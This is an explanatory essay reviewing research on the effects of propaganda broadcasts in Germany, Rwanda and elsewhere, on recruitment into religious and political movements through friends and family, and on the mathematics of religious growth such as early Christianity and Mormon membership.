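The study also measured existing antisemitism by the 1924 vote for an antisemitic party that stood in for the banned Nazis. In cities where that vote was one standard deviation above average, radio increased deportations about twice as much as in an average city. In the quarter of cities where the vote was lowest, radio typically had no effect, so by this measure the broadcasts did not backfire among unsympathetic audiences.

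Propaganda can increase denunciations without changing anyone's opinion. Someone who already hated his Jewish neighbours might learn from the radio that the state would welcome a denunciation. Adena and colleagues call this coordination, meaning that the broadcast signals what people can do without punishment. They argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because coordination could raise denunciations or leave them unchanged, but not reduce them. A listener with no wish to harm anyone wouldn't act on the news that harm is permitted, but that news wouldn't make him behave better either. If denunciations fell, some listeners must have changed their minds. Adena and colleagues suggest that people who knew the broadcasts were false came to trust the regime less, which made them harder to pressure in other ways and may have made some more willing to hide Jews.

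This is a good argument that the broadcasts changed minds in the more tolerant cities, but in the opposite direction from the one intended. It doesn't show that they changed minds in the hostile cities, where coordination alone could explain the increase. The evidence for backfire is also uneven, since the fall in letters is highly significant but the fall in deportations is significant only at the 10% level. Deportations may have fallen partly because Jewish listeners who heard the threats most clearly emigrated sooner, leaving fewer people to deport, but that would not explain why they fell only in cities without a medieval pogrom.

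### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the murder of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Their station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called Tutsis cockroaches and demanded their extermination. It also told listeners that the government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that Hutus had to kill or be killed.

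Rwanda is almost all hills, so it suits the method better than Germany does. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared 1,065 villages with others in the same commune, or local district, and controlled for altitude and distance from RTLM's two transmitters. It measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted. The courts handled about 77,000 cases of organised violence, mostly by militias, and 433,000 cases of killing and assault by people outside the militias.

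Villages with full RTLM reception had an estimated 62 to 69% more prosecutions than villages with none. Reception of the government's older station, Radio Rwanda, whose broadcasts were much less extreme, made no significant difference, so access to radio alone does not explain the result. RTLM's effect was weaker where people had more schooling, and was about half as large where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was six percentage points higher.

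Yanagizawa-Drott separated the station's direct effects from its spillovers. The direct effect is the additional violence in villages that could hear RTLM. A spillover is additional violence in a village because people in neighbouring villages could hear it. Spillovers in militia violence extended about ten kilometres and account for an estimated 16,000 of the people prosecuted for it, compared with 6,000 for direct effects. Violence by individuals had no detectable spillovers. In all, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 prosecutions to RTLM, or 9.9% of the total.

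In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), the political scientist Scott Straus had already rejected the popular belief that RTLM was a main cause of the genocide. He drew on the timing and content of the broadcasts and on interviews with 210 perpetrators. Local people had recruited most of the perpetrators, and the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. A 2019 version of the article concludes that radio had "some marginal and conditional effects", including certain attacks it instigated in and around the capital.

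The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Many people would call a tenth of all participation marginal. If RTLM won over a few hard-liners who then recruited their neighbours, most perpetrators could truthfully report that a person, not the radio, had brought them in. One of Straus's main claims was that broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, a blog post on an early version of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, points out that an average effect across villages cannot disprove this.

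Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. About 34% of Rwandan households owned a radio, but according to Yanagizawa-Drott's map only about 20% of the population had reception. Rwandans listened in bars, at work and at other people's houses. One militia member spent his mornings listening to a radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. Danning also found that adding reception to the statistical model did not improve its predictions for villages that weren't used to fit it.

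Neither objection refutes the finding. If listening varied less between villages than reception did, the comparison would more likely understate RTLM's effect than show one that didn't exist. And even if RTLM caused a tenth of the violence, taking it into account might improve predictions very little.

A bigger problem is that other studies have not reproduced the result. Danning reports that the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm compared whole communes and found no significant link between coverage and the level of killing, although she had earlier found that violence began sooner where coverage was greater. Comparing communes misses the differences between nearby villages that Yanagizawa-Drott's design depends on. But research published in 2024, which measured both coverage and participation more accurately, similarly found that violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas that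 could receive RTLM, but that coverage was not significantly associated with participation. The station may have hastened the killing more than it increased the number of killers, and the estimate of 51,000 now seems unreliable.

### A priest, a foreign station and a film

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, had about 30 million American listeners a week in the 1930s. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 but campaigned against him in 1936. In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, Wang (2021) used differences in signal strength due to terrain and found that exposure to the broadcasts lowered Roosevelt's vote. Wang estimated the effect at about two percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, according to his summary in ScienceNews' profile *Tianyi Wang*. On the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, he gave a persuasion rate of about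 28%, compared with 6 to 20% in typical studies of news media. The effects were larger among Catholics and lasted after Coughlin left the air.

This is one of the most impressive results for any broadcaster, yet Roosevelt carried 46 of the 48 states. Coughlin turned some listeners against Roosevelt, but very few of them followed him to a new party. He had promised nine million votes for his own candidate, William Lemke, who received fewer than 900,000.

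In the 2000s, a decade after the war between Serbs and Croats, Croats living near the Serbian border could often pick up Serbian public radio. The station was meant for Serbs in Serbia, and Croats listened mostly for its non-political programmes, but its nationalist content offended them. DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism*, found that Croatian villages with reception gave more votes to extreme nationalist parties and had more graffiti insulting Serbs. A laboratory experiment confirmed that hearing the station increased hostility to Serbs. According to a 2012 draft of the study, some of the extra votes came from people who would otherwise have voted for a moderate nationalist party. The broadcasts thus pushed listeners away from the Serbian view and strengthened the nationalism that many of them already held.

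*The Birth of a Nation*, a silent film of 1915, presented the founders of the Ku Klux Klan as heroes. It toured the United States for five years. Using the dates it reached each county, Ang (2023) found that lynchings and race riots rose about fivefold in the month after it arrived. But these events were rare. The country had about 60 lynchings a year in some 3,000 counties, so nearly all counties would still have had none that month.

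Ang also asked whether the film helped to revive the Klan. Exhibitors might have favoured racist counties, so he used the location of theatres built before the film's release to predict where it would play. He found that the film increased local support for the Klan in the 1920s, and that the counties it toured have more hate groups and hate crimes a century later. But places with theatres may have differed from others in ways that also helped the Klan to recruit, and other causes could explain a link across a hundred years. Kaestner (2023), in *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"*, challenges the evidence on violence, the Klan and modern hate groups.

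The film may also have softened an old hatred between white Northerners and Southerners, whose families had fought each other in the Civil War. *Reconciliation Narratives* (Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues, 2023) found that screenings made public language more patriotic and less divisive, and that more men enlisted in the army. The two groups drew closer together, apparently because the film gave them Black Americans as a common enemy.

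### Activation, licence and reversal

| Medium | Outcome | Estimated effect | Whom it moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-government German radio, 1929–30 | Nazi vote, September 1930 | −4.1 points nationally | Voters who had mostly never supported the Nazis |
| Nazi-run German radio, early 1933 | Nazi vote, March 1933 | +2.9 points nationally | More effect where groups already turning to the party were numerous |
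| Nazi-run German radio, later 1930s | Deportations; letters to *Der Stürmer* | Per standard deviation of signal: about +15% for both in cities with a medieval pogrom; −28% and −45% in cities without | People in historically antisemitic cities; those in more tolerant ones moved the opposite way |
| RTLM, Rwanda, 1994 | Prosecutions for genocide | 9.9% of the total (disputed) | Militia members and people they recruited nearby; more effect where schooling was low |
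| Coughlin's US broadcasts | Roosevelt's vote, 1936 | About −2 points per standard deviation of exposure | Catholics most of all |
| Serbian radio in Croatia | Extreme nationalist vote; hostile graffiti | Both higher in villages with reception | Some moderate nationalists, who became more extreme |
| *The Birth of a Nation* | Lynchings and riots; Klan support | Violence up about fivefold in the month after arrival; more Klan support (both disputed) | Unclear, since the data describe counties and not viewers |

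The effects in the table can't be ranked by size, because a standard deviation of radio signal means something different in each country. The last column is easier to compare. In most of these cases, broadcasts moved people further in a direction they already favoured. Danning cites a similar result for broadband internet, which increased racial hate crimes in the United States only in areas where racism was already more common.

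Broadcasts can affect what people do without changing what they believe. One way is activation, which makes an existing view matter more in how people act. Serbian radio seems to have worked this way when it reminded Croats of an enemy. Another is licence, which tells people that they may act on a view without punishment, or that the authorities expect them to. Because of licence, an extreme act such as denouncing a neighbour or joining a massacre may not mean that a broadcast changed many beliefs. A person who already hates the victims may only have to learn that the police will not interfere.

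Coughlin fits this pattern least well. Many of the listeners he turned against Roosevelt had presumably voted for Roosevelt four years earlier, some at Coughlin's urging. He may have drawn on their frustration with the Depression and their trust in a priest, but they did reverse their vote. The reconciliation that Esposito and colleagues found also fits poorly, although the film achieved it by appealing to a racism that most of its audience already shared.

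The pro-government broadcasts of 1930 are another apparent exception. They had a high persuasion rate despite working against the political trend, but they had little existing commitment to overcome. Only 2.6% of voters had chosen the Nazis in 1928, so the government was asking nearly all its listeners to continue not voting for them. Adena and colleagues cite an even higher rate, 65%, for an independent Russian television channel that urged viewers not to vote for the government's party in 1999. That party was only a few months old, so few viewers can have been very loyal to it.

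A receptive audience doesn't guarantee success, either. Many East Germans disliked their government, but Danning cites research that found no association between access to West German television and protests in East Germany.

Mass broadcasting also sent the same programme to everyone within range, including hostile listeners whom a speaker in a friendly hall could mostly avoid. The antisemitic talks that encouraged denunciations in one city put people off in another, and the Nazis could not send the second city something milder. A more extreme broadcast might have gained more support in the first city and lost more in the second, so it is far from clear that better or stronger propaganda would have increased total support.

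## Recruitment through family, friends and acquaintances

Local people recruited most of the Rwandans who took part in the genocide, and most converts to new religions also join through someone they know. A friend can reach far fewer people than a broadcaster can, but may have far more influence over each of them. The difference in influence is hard to measure because people choose their friends, and recruiters choose which friends to invite.

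### Friends first, doctrine later

In 1959 a former professor came from Korea to the Pacific Northwest as a missionary for Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church, preaching that God would restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967. In two years she won five fully committed converts, and the group then moved to a large city on the West Coast. Lofland and Stark studied the group there from early 1962 to mid-1963 for *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), and counted 21 converts. They also interviewed the converts' families and workmates, and people who had shown interest but never joined. They changed all the names and called the missionary Miss Lee.

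Lofland and Stark proposed that a convert must meet seven conditions. Three are predispositions: the person has long felt some acute tension, tends to look for religious solutions, and has become a religious seeker. The other four concern the encounter with the group. It comes at a turning point in the person's life, and the person forms a bond with a member and has weak or no bonds with outsiders. To devote their life to the cause, the person also needs daily contact with members who have already done so.

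The first converts came in a chain that began when Miss Lee won over Bertha, a housewife who was new to the area. Bertha's friends Minnie Mae and Alice followed, as did Alice's husband Merwin and his workmate Elmer. People often became attached to members while they still doubted the doctrine, and Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." Lester, a graduate student, entrusted his life to Miss Lee and was still working through his intellectual objections weeks later.

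Ties to outsiders discouraged people from joining. A newly married student grew close to Lester and Miss Lee and began to accept their message, but the meetings embarrassed his wife. One night he announced in tears that he was finished with the group, though he still thought its message was probably true and stopped believing it only months later. Most people who did join had nobody close enough to object. Some had recently moved or were estranged from their families, and one man told his mother in Germany only when it was too late for her to interfere.

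Miss Lee's first followers agreed with her for many months, but gave up their money and spare time only after she moved into Alice and Merwin's house, a few dozen yards from Bertha and Minnie Mae. Personal contact thus seems to have affected how committed followers became, as well as how many people joined.

Lofland and Stark's sample was small and peculiar, with full information on only 15 converts. They had no comparison group of similar people who had never met the sect. Breschel reports in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* that Lofland later said the model was never meant to be applied more widely.

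In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) tested the model on the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement. Snow took part in the movement for a year and a half, and they also analysed 504 testimonies from its newspaper. On average, members recalled about three personal problems from before they joined, but this is weak evidence that tension matters, because such problems were also common among ordinary Americans. In a 1957 survey, about 75% had trouble raising their children, and 19% had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown. Converts also learn to reinterpret their past, so they may remember it as worse than it seemed at the time. Snow and Phillips found little support for the model as a whole, but concluded that conversion is very unlikely without personal bonds and intensive contact with members.

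### From the doorstep to the living room

The best-known numbers on recruitment through personal ties come from *Networks of Faith* (1980), in which Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge used Mormon Church records to compare the results of different ways of meeting a missionary.

| How the missionaries met the person | Share who converted |
|---|---|
| Knocking on doors | 0.1% |
| Covert referral: a member supplied the name, but the missionaries did not say so | 7% |
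| Overt referral: the missionaries could mention the member | 8% |
| Meeting in the home of a Mormon friend or relative | About 50% |

*The Basis of Mormon Success* (Stark, 1998) concludes that friends and relatives arouse serious interest, and missionaries then provide the instruction, so missionaries are not the main agents of conversion.

The success rate in a friend's home is 500 times the rate at the door, but this ratio overstates how much friendship adds to a missionary's persuasiveness, because people who accept such an invitation are already unusually willing. *How to Share the Gospel* (1974), an article in the Church's magazine *Ensign*, gives members thirteen steps, the last of which is the meeting with missionaries. Members should begin by choosing a family, perhaps one that has asked about the Church, has recently lost a relative, or has just moved in and has no close friends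 nearby. Invitations, outings and social evenings follow, and members avoid discussing religion at first. The article also recommends befriending several families at once, since it may take several to find one that is "really ready". The 50% rate therefore applies to people who have had many earlier chances to lose interest.

The covert referrals suggest that selection is important. The missionaries did not tell people in this group that a friend had referred them, yet the group converted at 70 times the rate of people who answered a knock at the door. Revealing the friend's name raised the conversion rate by only one percentage point. Some members had probably already talked to these friends about their faith, but members also chose people who seemed likely to listen.

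The table also compares different groups. The rate for door-knocking includes everyone who said no at once, while the rate for home meetings includes only people who agreed to a meeting. A fairer comparison starts with "investigators", the Mormon term for people who have agreed to learn about the faith. Cumorah's *The Law of the Harvest*, a guide to missionary work, quotes figures for North America from Dallin Oaks, a Church leader. About 2 to 3% of investigators whom missionaries found on their own were baptised, against 20 to 30% of those found through members. By this measure, the rate is about ten times higher with a personal tie, not 500 times, and selection still accounts for some of the difference.

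A personal introduction also takes time to arrange. Cumorah supposes that missionaries need ten 90-minute visits to members to get one referral, and that one referral in five becomes an investigator, which makes 75 hours per investigator. In that time they could approach 2,250 strangers and find about 22 investigators, if one stranger in a hundred became one. At the midpoints of Oaks's baptism rates, missionaries would need about 300 hours per convert through referrals and 133 hours by approaching strangers. The guide favours approaching strangers, and its inputs are rough assumptions that would be wrong for a place like Utah, where members are numerous. But the calculation shows how a method that produces ten times as many baptisms per investigator can still bring in fewer converts in the same number of hours.

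Members also run out of suitable friends. Cumorah reports that the share of American investigators who came through members fell from 42% in 1987 to 20% in 1997, even though missionaries were spending more time with members.

### Who went to Mississippi

In 1980 David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson compared how various religious and political movements had found their members. In all but one, more than half the recruits had come through relatives or friends, and in several the share was over 90%. Everton's *Networks and Religion* reviews many later studies with similar results. In one, 83% of members of a global jihadist network had joined through some kind of social tie.

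The exception in the 1980 study was the Hare Krishna movement, which mostly recruited strangers in public places. It required members to cut their ties with outsiders, so they had few friends left to bring in. Living among believers strengthened commitment in Miss Lee's group, but the Hare Krishna case suggests that isolating members also limits how many people they can recruit. Stark argues that a successful movement needs strong ties among its members and must also let them keep friends outside.

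None of these percentages shows that ties cause people to join, because they cover only the people who joined. If 90% of a movement's recruits had a friend in it, but so did 90% of the neighbours who stayed away, having a friend in the movement wouldn't explain why some people joined and others didn't.

The sociologist Doug McAdam found a better comparison in the records of Freedom Summer. In 1964 the project brought hundreds of volunteers, mostly white students from northern colleges, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in summer schools. The work was dangerous, and in June members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers. McAdam obtained the original applications and compared 720 people who went with 239 who had been accepted but withdrew.

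McAdam compared people who took part in the 1964 Freedom Summer project with people who applied but withdrew. Both groups had been willing to go when they applied, and their attitudes to the cause were similar. Those who went had belonged to more political organisations, had done more civil rights work and had more ties to other participants. McAdam traced these ties partly through the applications, which asked applicants whom to keep informed of their activities. Applicants with close friends among the other participants were more likely to go, while more distant connections mattered much less.

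This comparison removes some, but not all, of the selection that makes the Mormon figures so hard to interpret. Students who were more committed to civil rights would have made more activist friends, and a few answers on a form may not capture the difference in commitment. In a 1993 follow-up, McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen also found that ties encouraged people to take part when they supported an identity that the person valued and that fitted the project, such as being a Christian or a socialist, but did not matter in themselves. Other ties could discourage people, and many volunteers had worried parents.

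### Luther's correspondents

Martin Luther, a professor at Wittenberg in Saxony, began his public attack on Church practices in 1517. By 1530 many cities of the Holy Roman Empire, a collection of German and neighbouring states, had adopted Protestantism. In *Multiplex network ties and the spatial diffusion of radical innovations*, Becker, Hsiao and colleagues (2020) asked whether cities with personal links to Luther were more likely to have done so by that date. They reconstructed his network from his letters, his travels and the enrolment of students at Wittenberg, who could bring his ideas home.

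idw's *Luther's network of relationships was crucial to the early spread of the Reformation* (2025), a press release, gives some of the raw figures. Half the cities that Luther visited were Protestant by 1530, against 16% of those he did not visit. Among towns that sent students to Wittenberg, 38% had adopted the Reformation, against 7% of towns that sent none.

These gaps of 34 and 31 points can't be attributed entirely to the ties. Luther probably visited towns where he expected a welcome, and towns that already leaned his way may have been more willing to send students to his university. Distance is another problem, since nearby towns could more easily receive a visit or send a student. *Adopting a New Religion* (Cantoni, 2011) found that a territory's distance from Wittenberg strongly predicted whether its ruler introduced Protestantism, but gave a political explanation. Breaking with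 Rome was legally risky, so rulers did better to wait until powerful neighbours had done it first.

Becker and colleagues used regression analysis and simulations of how the Reformation might have spread. They found that Luther's personal ties and the trade routes between cities together made the early breakthrough possible. His ties alone were not enough because, according to Monash University's *This social network changed the world as we know it*, too many of the cities linked to him would have had to convert because of him rather than for other reasons. Personal links seem to have established the movement in scattered cities, from which it spread to their trading partners.

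A movement that spreads from friend to friend will also reach people whose other friends disapprove. *Competing social influence in contested diffusion* (Becker, Pfaff and colleagues, 2023) added the letters, travels and followers of Erasmus, the Dutch scholar who wanted to reform the Church without leaving it. Luther's network was associated with the spread of Protestantism and Erasmus's with its suppression. This fits what the paper calls "fire-fighting", in which opponents use their influence only once the new idea has begun to spread. Erasmus's friends had something like the effect that the young wife had on Miss Lee's student.

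### What a friend adds to the message

One of the largest experiments on social influence took place on Facebook on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. Nearly all of its adult American users saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had reported voting, while 1% saw the reminder without the pictures and another 1% saw no reminder. For *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (2012), Robert Bond and colleagues checked a large sample of users against public voting records. The plain reminder had no measurable effect on turnout, but the one with friends' pictures raised it by about 0.4 percentage points. That is a tiny effect on an easy act, but Facebook assigned the versions at random, so selection can't explain it.

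A friend who belongs to a demanding movement can give a potential recruit grounds for trust that a stranger with the same pamphlet cannot. People who know a member well can judge whether the member is honest and sane, and can see whether the new faith has done the member any good.

Friends also provide repeated contact. When a new follower of Miss Lee's wavered, other believers were there to talk the person through it, and they interpreted the day's small events as part of a battle between good and evil spirits. A broadcaster can't tell when a particular listener has begun to doubt. Of everything a friend provides, repeated contact would be the easiest for an AI system to imitate.

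Friends also make it harder to refuse. Someone who turns down a close friend for the fifth time may damage the friendship, while turning away a missionary at the door carries no such risk. The same pressure can keep a person out, as it did with the married student. Everton quotes an argument that people with no close relationships can break social rules more freely, because they have no attachments to lose.

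Finally, friends provide company in the new belief. Stark and Bainbridge studied a doomsday group that had formed mainly among relatives. Everton reports that 14% of the leaders' direct relatives left the group, compared with 25% of members related only to the leaders' relatives and two-thirds of members with no relatives in the group. Members with no relatives in the group could leave without losing any family. But the leaders' relatives may also have been more devoted from the start, so family ties may not explain all of the difference.

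### Why one contact may not be enough

The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that news travels furthest through acquaintances, because close friends mostly know the same people, while an acquaintance may belong to a different circle. Damon Centola and Michael Macy, in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), argued that this does not hold for behaviour that is demanding, risky or controversial. They called such behaviour a complex contagion because people need to see several others adopt it before they will do so themselves, whereas one person is enough to pass on a simple contagion such as a rumour or a virus.

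Centola and Macy gave four reasons why repeated contact with one participant is no substitute for contact with several. A strike or protest is less risky and more likely to succeed when others take part. A surprising claim is easier to believe when several people vouch for it independently, and an odd practice seems more respectable when several acquaintances follow it. Excitement can also build as people share it.

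Suppose people stand in a large circle and each knows the two nearest people on either side. Each person joins a sect once two of their acquaintances have. If persons 1 and 2 join, person 3 knows both and joins too. Person 4 knows persons 2 and 3 and follows, and eventually the whole circle joins. Now let person 1 also know person 50, on the far side. Person 50 would hear a rumour directly from person 1 but would not yet join the sect, because they know only one member. If distant ties like this replaced too many local ones, the sect could stop spreading.

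Centola tested the idea in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He assigned 1,528 people to online communities, gave each person several anonymous "health buddies", and sent them a message whenever a buddy signed up to a health forum. In some communities a person's buddies were also linked to one another, and in others the links were random. People had the same number of buddies in both kinds of community. About 54% signed up in the clustered communities, against 38% in the random ones, and people were more likely to sign up after a second message than after one. The buddies were strangers and the forum was free, so the experiment supports the theory only for a mild case.

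Jared Rubin, one of Becker's co-authors, points out in Broadstreet's *Networks in History* that early Protestants risked being burned alive, so a city that knew its neighbours had converted at least knew it would have allies. Wurpts, Corcoran and Pfaff studied the ties between towns of the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance, in *The Diffusion of Protestantism in Northern Europe* and found evidence of both simple and complex contagion.

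If a demanding belief does spread this way, a single persuader is at a disadvantage that eloquence may not overcome. Even a very convincing speaker is only one source, and the listener may still be waiting to see what a sister and two colleagues do.

### Recruiting strangers

Carsten Vala and Kevin O'Brien challenged the importance of existing ties in *Attraction without Networks* (2007), arguing that China's illegal Protestant churches recruit a substantial number of their members from among strangers. Rodney Stark and Xiuhua Wang gave contrary evidence in *A Star in the East* (2015), reporting that 90% of rural Chinese Christians had first encountered Christianity through acquaintances, relatives or neighbours. Everton notes that they did not address the earlier study directly. The two accounts could both be true, since the 90% figure covers only the countryside and even a tenth of the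 converts in a country of China's size would be a lot of people.

The evidence from early Mormon records is also mixed. *The Early Church, Social Networks, and Conversion*, a sociologist's post on the blog Times and Seasons, maps who knew whom before joining. The earliest members mostly belonged to a few family clusters, which supports Stark. But the post also examines 166 members from Kirtland, Ohio, the Church's next centre, whose records show how they first heard of the Church. About 47% named missionaries or printed materials. Some of them may have known members already, and a first encounter isn't necessarily what convinces someone, but these records make it hard to argue that strangers mattered little.

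Strangers can be especially valuable recruits because they know people whom the members do not. Parley Pratt had no connection to any Mormon before he joined in 1830. He led the Church to Sidney Rigdon, a preacher in Ohio, who brought in more than a hundred of his congregation. Pratt's conversion therefore led to more than a third of the Church's 280 members at the end of that year, although Rigdon's congregation followed a man they already knew.

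A family tie also helped Mormon missionaries in Britain, which seems at first to be a clearer case of recruitment by public preaching. James Fielding, the minister who first lent them his chapel, was the brother of one of the missionaries. They landed in 1837, baptised several hundred people by the end of the year, and had built a membership of over 30,000 by 1850. Stark adds that they offered free seats to people whom other churches charged for pews, and a prospect of emigrating to America.

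Cumorah describes a rough natural experiment in Ukraine. Mormon missionaries were free to approach strangers in Donetsk and Kharkov, but in Dnipropetrovsk local law barred foreign missionaries from doing so without an invitation, so they had to rely on introductions by members. All three cities had similar numbers of missionaries, yet by 2001 Donetsk and Kharkov had about 700 members each and Dnipropetrovsk had 250. Three cities are too few to settle much, and a government that restricts missionaries may also discourage converts in other ways. Still, one would expect this result if a new church in a foreign city had few members and soon ran out of their friends to recruit.

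## Growth, saturation and the loss of members

If converts go on to recruit their own friends, a movement can become enormous without anyone ever winning over a crowd. Rodney Stark made this point about early Christianity in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996). He supposed that the Roman Empire had about 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and about 6 million in 300, roughly a tenth of its population. Their numbers therefore multiplied 6,000-fold in 26 decades. If *g* is the growth per decade, then

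$$1{,}000 \times (1+g)^{26} = 6{,}000{,}000, \quad \text{so} \quad g = 6{,}000^{1/26} - 1 \approx 0.40$$

Growth of 40% a decade, or 3.42% a year, doubles a population in just over 20 years. There would have been about 7,500 Christians in the year 100 and 218,000 in 200, so nearly all the growth in numbers came in the third century.

At Stark's growth rate for Christianity, a hundred Christians had to gain only three or four people a year, after deaths and departures. Historians had long believed that such growth required bursts of mass conversion, as Stark recalled in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*. He had also seen comparable growth in a modern church. In his table, Mormon membership rose from 133,628 in 1880 to 4,639,822 in 1980, or 43% a decade.

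### Two guesses and an average

The historian Bart Ehrman doubts the starting figure of 1,000. He thinks the New Testament indicates that only about 20 people came to believe in the resurrection soon after Jesus's death. Christianity had to grow by 56% a decade to get from 20 people in the year 30 to 6 million in 312, when the emperor Constantine converted. Starting with 40 believers lowers the rate to just under 53%, and also ending with only 5 million lowers it further, to just under 52%.

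Large errors in the endpoints barely change the rate, because compounding spreads them over 28 decades. Stark's conclusion is therefore hard to overturn, but almost any pair of guesses would also have produced a modest-looking rate. Small differences in the rate have a much larger effect when the calculation runs forwards. If Stark's 1,000 Christians had grown by 56% a decade instead of 40%, they would have numbered 105 million by AD 300, more than the empire's whole population of about 60 million.

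In *How Fast Did Early Christianity Grow?*, Ehrman says that specialists in early Christianity received Stark's book badly, partly because Stark used ancient sources uncritically, but he still thinks the calculations are its most significant part. Both endpoints of those calculations are guesses. The surviving sources contain no reliable statistics and tend to exaggerate. The Acts of the Apostles, for example, has some 8,000 people in Jerusalem converting within a couple of months. In *How Many Christians Were There?*, Ehrman told a reader that the usual figure of 5 or 6 million is also a guess, though one based on some data. It's also unclear whom to count, because when the head of a household converted, slaves and relatives might follow regardless of what they privately believed.

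The constant rate is also an assumption, which Ehrman treats as only an average. Patheos' *How Did Christianity Grow from 20 people to 30 million* quotes a more realistic path from his book, with growth of 300% a decade at first and perhaps 60% from Paul's death to the end of the first century. Starting from 20 people, that gives about 1,300 Christians in the year 60 and 8,400 in 100, after which 36% a decade is enough to reach 6 million by 312. The early pace could not have lasted, because at 300% a decade there would have been over a billion Christians by 160, several times the world's population. Mormon growth was also uneven, with membership falling by almost 5% in the five years to 1860 and rising by 42% in the five years to 1965.

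Some independent evidence supports Stark's curve. The historian Roger Bagnall had estimated the Christian share of Egypt's population from the names in surviving papyri, and Stark did not know of this work when he made his guess. In *Easter, Early Christians, and Cliodynamics*, Turchin fitted an S-shaped curve to Bagnall's figures and found it very close to Stark's. The same curve was later found to match the share of Christians among high Roman officials between 324 and 455. This second match is weaker evidence than it looks, because officials who served Christian emperors had reasons to convert that were unrelated to their friends.

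On an S-shaped curve, growth is almost exponential at first and slows as the movement runs out of people to convert. The early part of the curve looks much the same whether the movement will end up with a twentieth of the population or all of it, so anyone who extends it has to guess when growth will slow.

### What became of the Mormon projections

In 1984 Stark projected Mormon membership a century ahead, and Deseret News' *14 million Mormons and counting* gives the results. Growth of 30% a decade from 1980 would produce 63,939,000 Mormons by 2080, and growth of 50% would produce 267,452,000. Both rates seemed cautious, because the Church had averaged 61% a decade since 1950. As late as 2003, membership was above even the higher projection, but by 2010 it had fallen below it, with 14 million members against a projected 15.7 million.

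Other forecasters did worse. Stewart (2022), in *The End of Growth?*, cites a 1996 projection of between 36.4 million and 121 million members by 2020. In 2020 the Church reported 16.7 million. Stewart blames the assumption that fertility, conversion and retention (the share of recruits who are still members after a stated time) would hold steady.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026) reported 17,887,212 members at the end of 2025. Stark's two growth rates imply 15.1 million and 28.8 million for that date. Membership is still above the lower projection because it grew rapidly in the 1980s and 1990s. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by only 1.3% a year, about half the lower rate, and at that pace it would fall below the lower projection in the late 2030s.

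The Church also baptised 385,490 converts in 2025, more than in any previous year. The old record was 330,877 in 1990, according to Church News (2026). But the number of converts per hundred members fell from 4.3 in 1990 to 2.2 in 2025. If existing members bring in new ones, a church that has more than doubled in size should bring in more than twice as many converts, but the number rose by only a sixth.

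Missionaries also became less productive, averaging 7.1 to 8 converts each per year in the 1980s but 3.4 to 3.7 between 2015 and 2019. The average was still 3.7 in 2023, based on figures from The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2024), but rose to 4.9 in 2025. Religion News Service's *How the LDS Church is growing — and shrinking* (2026) links the recent surge to a larger missionary force and to heavy social media advertising, often without the Church's name. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of missionaries rose by 16% and the number of converts by 53%, so extra missionaries explain only about a third of the increase. The advertisements may explain some of the rest. One recent convert, for example, was visited by Mormon missionaries after clicking on a link to ask for someone to come and pray with her.

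This looks like a gain in exposure. Advertising helps missionaries find willing people faster, but it doesn't necessarily make them better at convincing the unwilling. It also doesn't keep people once they have joined. The columnist who described these converts, herself a Latter-day Saint, has seen baptisms rise steadily in her own congregation, but relatively few of the newcomers keep attending.

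### Six thousand hours per baptism

Jehovah's Witnesses, who are known for preaching from door to door, recorded 1.79 billion hours of preaching and 269,517 baptisms in their *2023 Grand Totals*, or about 6,650 hours per baptism. That is more than three years of work at 40 hours a week. The *2019 Grand Totals* imply a similar figure, about 6,870 hours, so the pandemic does not explain it. Ordinary members had reported their hours since 1920 but stopped in November 2023 (Fortune, 2023), so no later figure exists for them.

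Converting an outsider may take more hours than this, since some of the people baptised are members' own children. On the other hand, former members told Fortune that they had felt pressure to meet quotas, so some of the reported hours may have involved little real preaching. A Mormon missionary who works 60 hours a week and brings in 4.9 converts a year spends about 640 hours on each. But people normally study with the Witnesses for months before baptism, while Mormon missionaries often baptise people within weeks, so the Witnesses' figure includes much work that Mormons do after baptism or not at all.

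The Witnesses kept growing even though they spent 6,870 hours preaching for each baptism. In 2019 about 8.5 million of them preached in an average month, for nearly five hours a week each, and over the year they baptised 3.6 people for every hundred active members. That is close to the annual growth rate in Stark's calculation, but his rate is net of losses. A religion can therefore become very large even if nearly all its attempts to recruit people fail, provided that enough members keep trying and enough recruits stay.

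### Births and departures

A movement's membership rises through conversions and births and falls through deaths and departures, so its growth rate can be a poor measure of persuasion. Most of early Christianity's growth must have come from conversion, though higher fertility may have helped in the cities. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Stark's book, Scott Alexander calculated that Christians could have grown by 40% a decade without converts if they had three times as many children as pagans in each thirty-year generation, but he doubted that fertility contributed so much. The Roman population held steady or grew slowly, which required roughly four to six children per woman because so many people died young. Tripling that would mean 12 to 18 births per woman, unless Christian children survived far more often than others.

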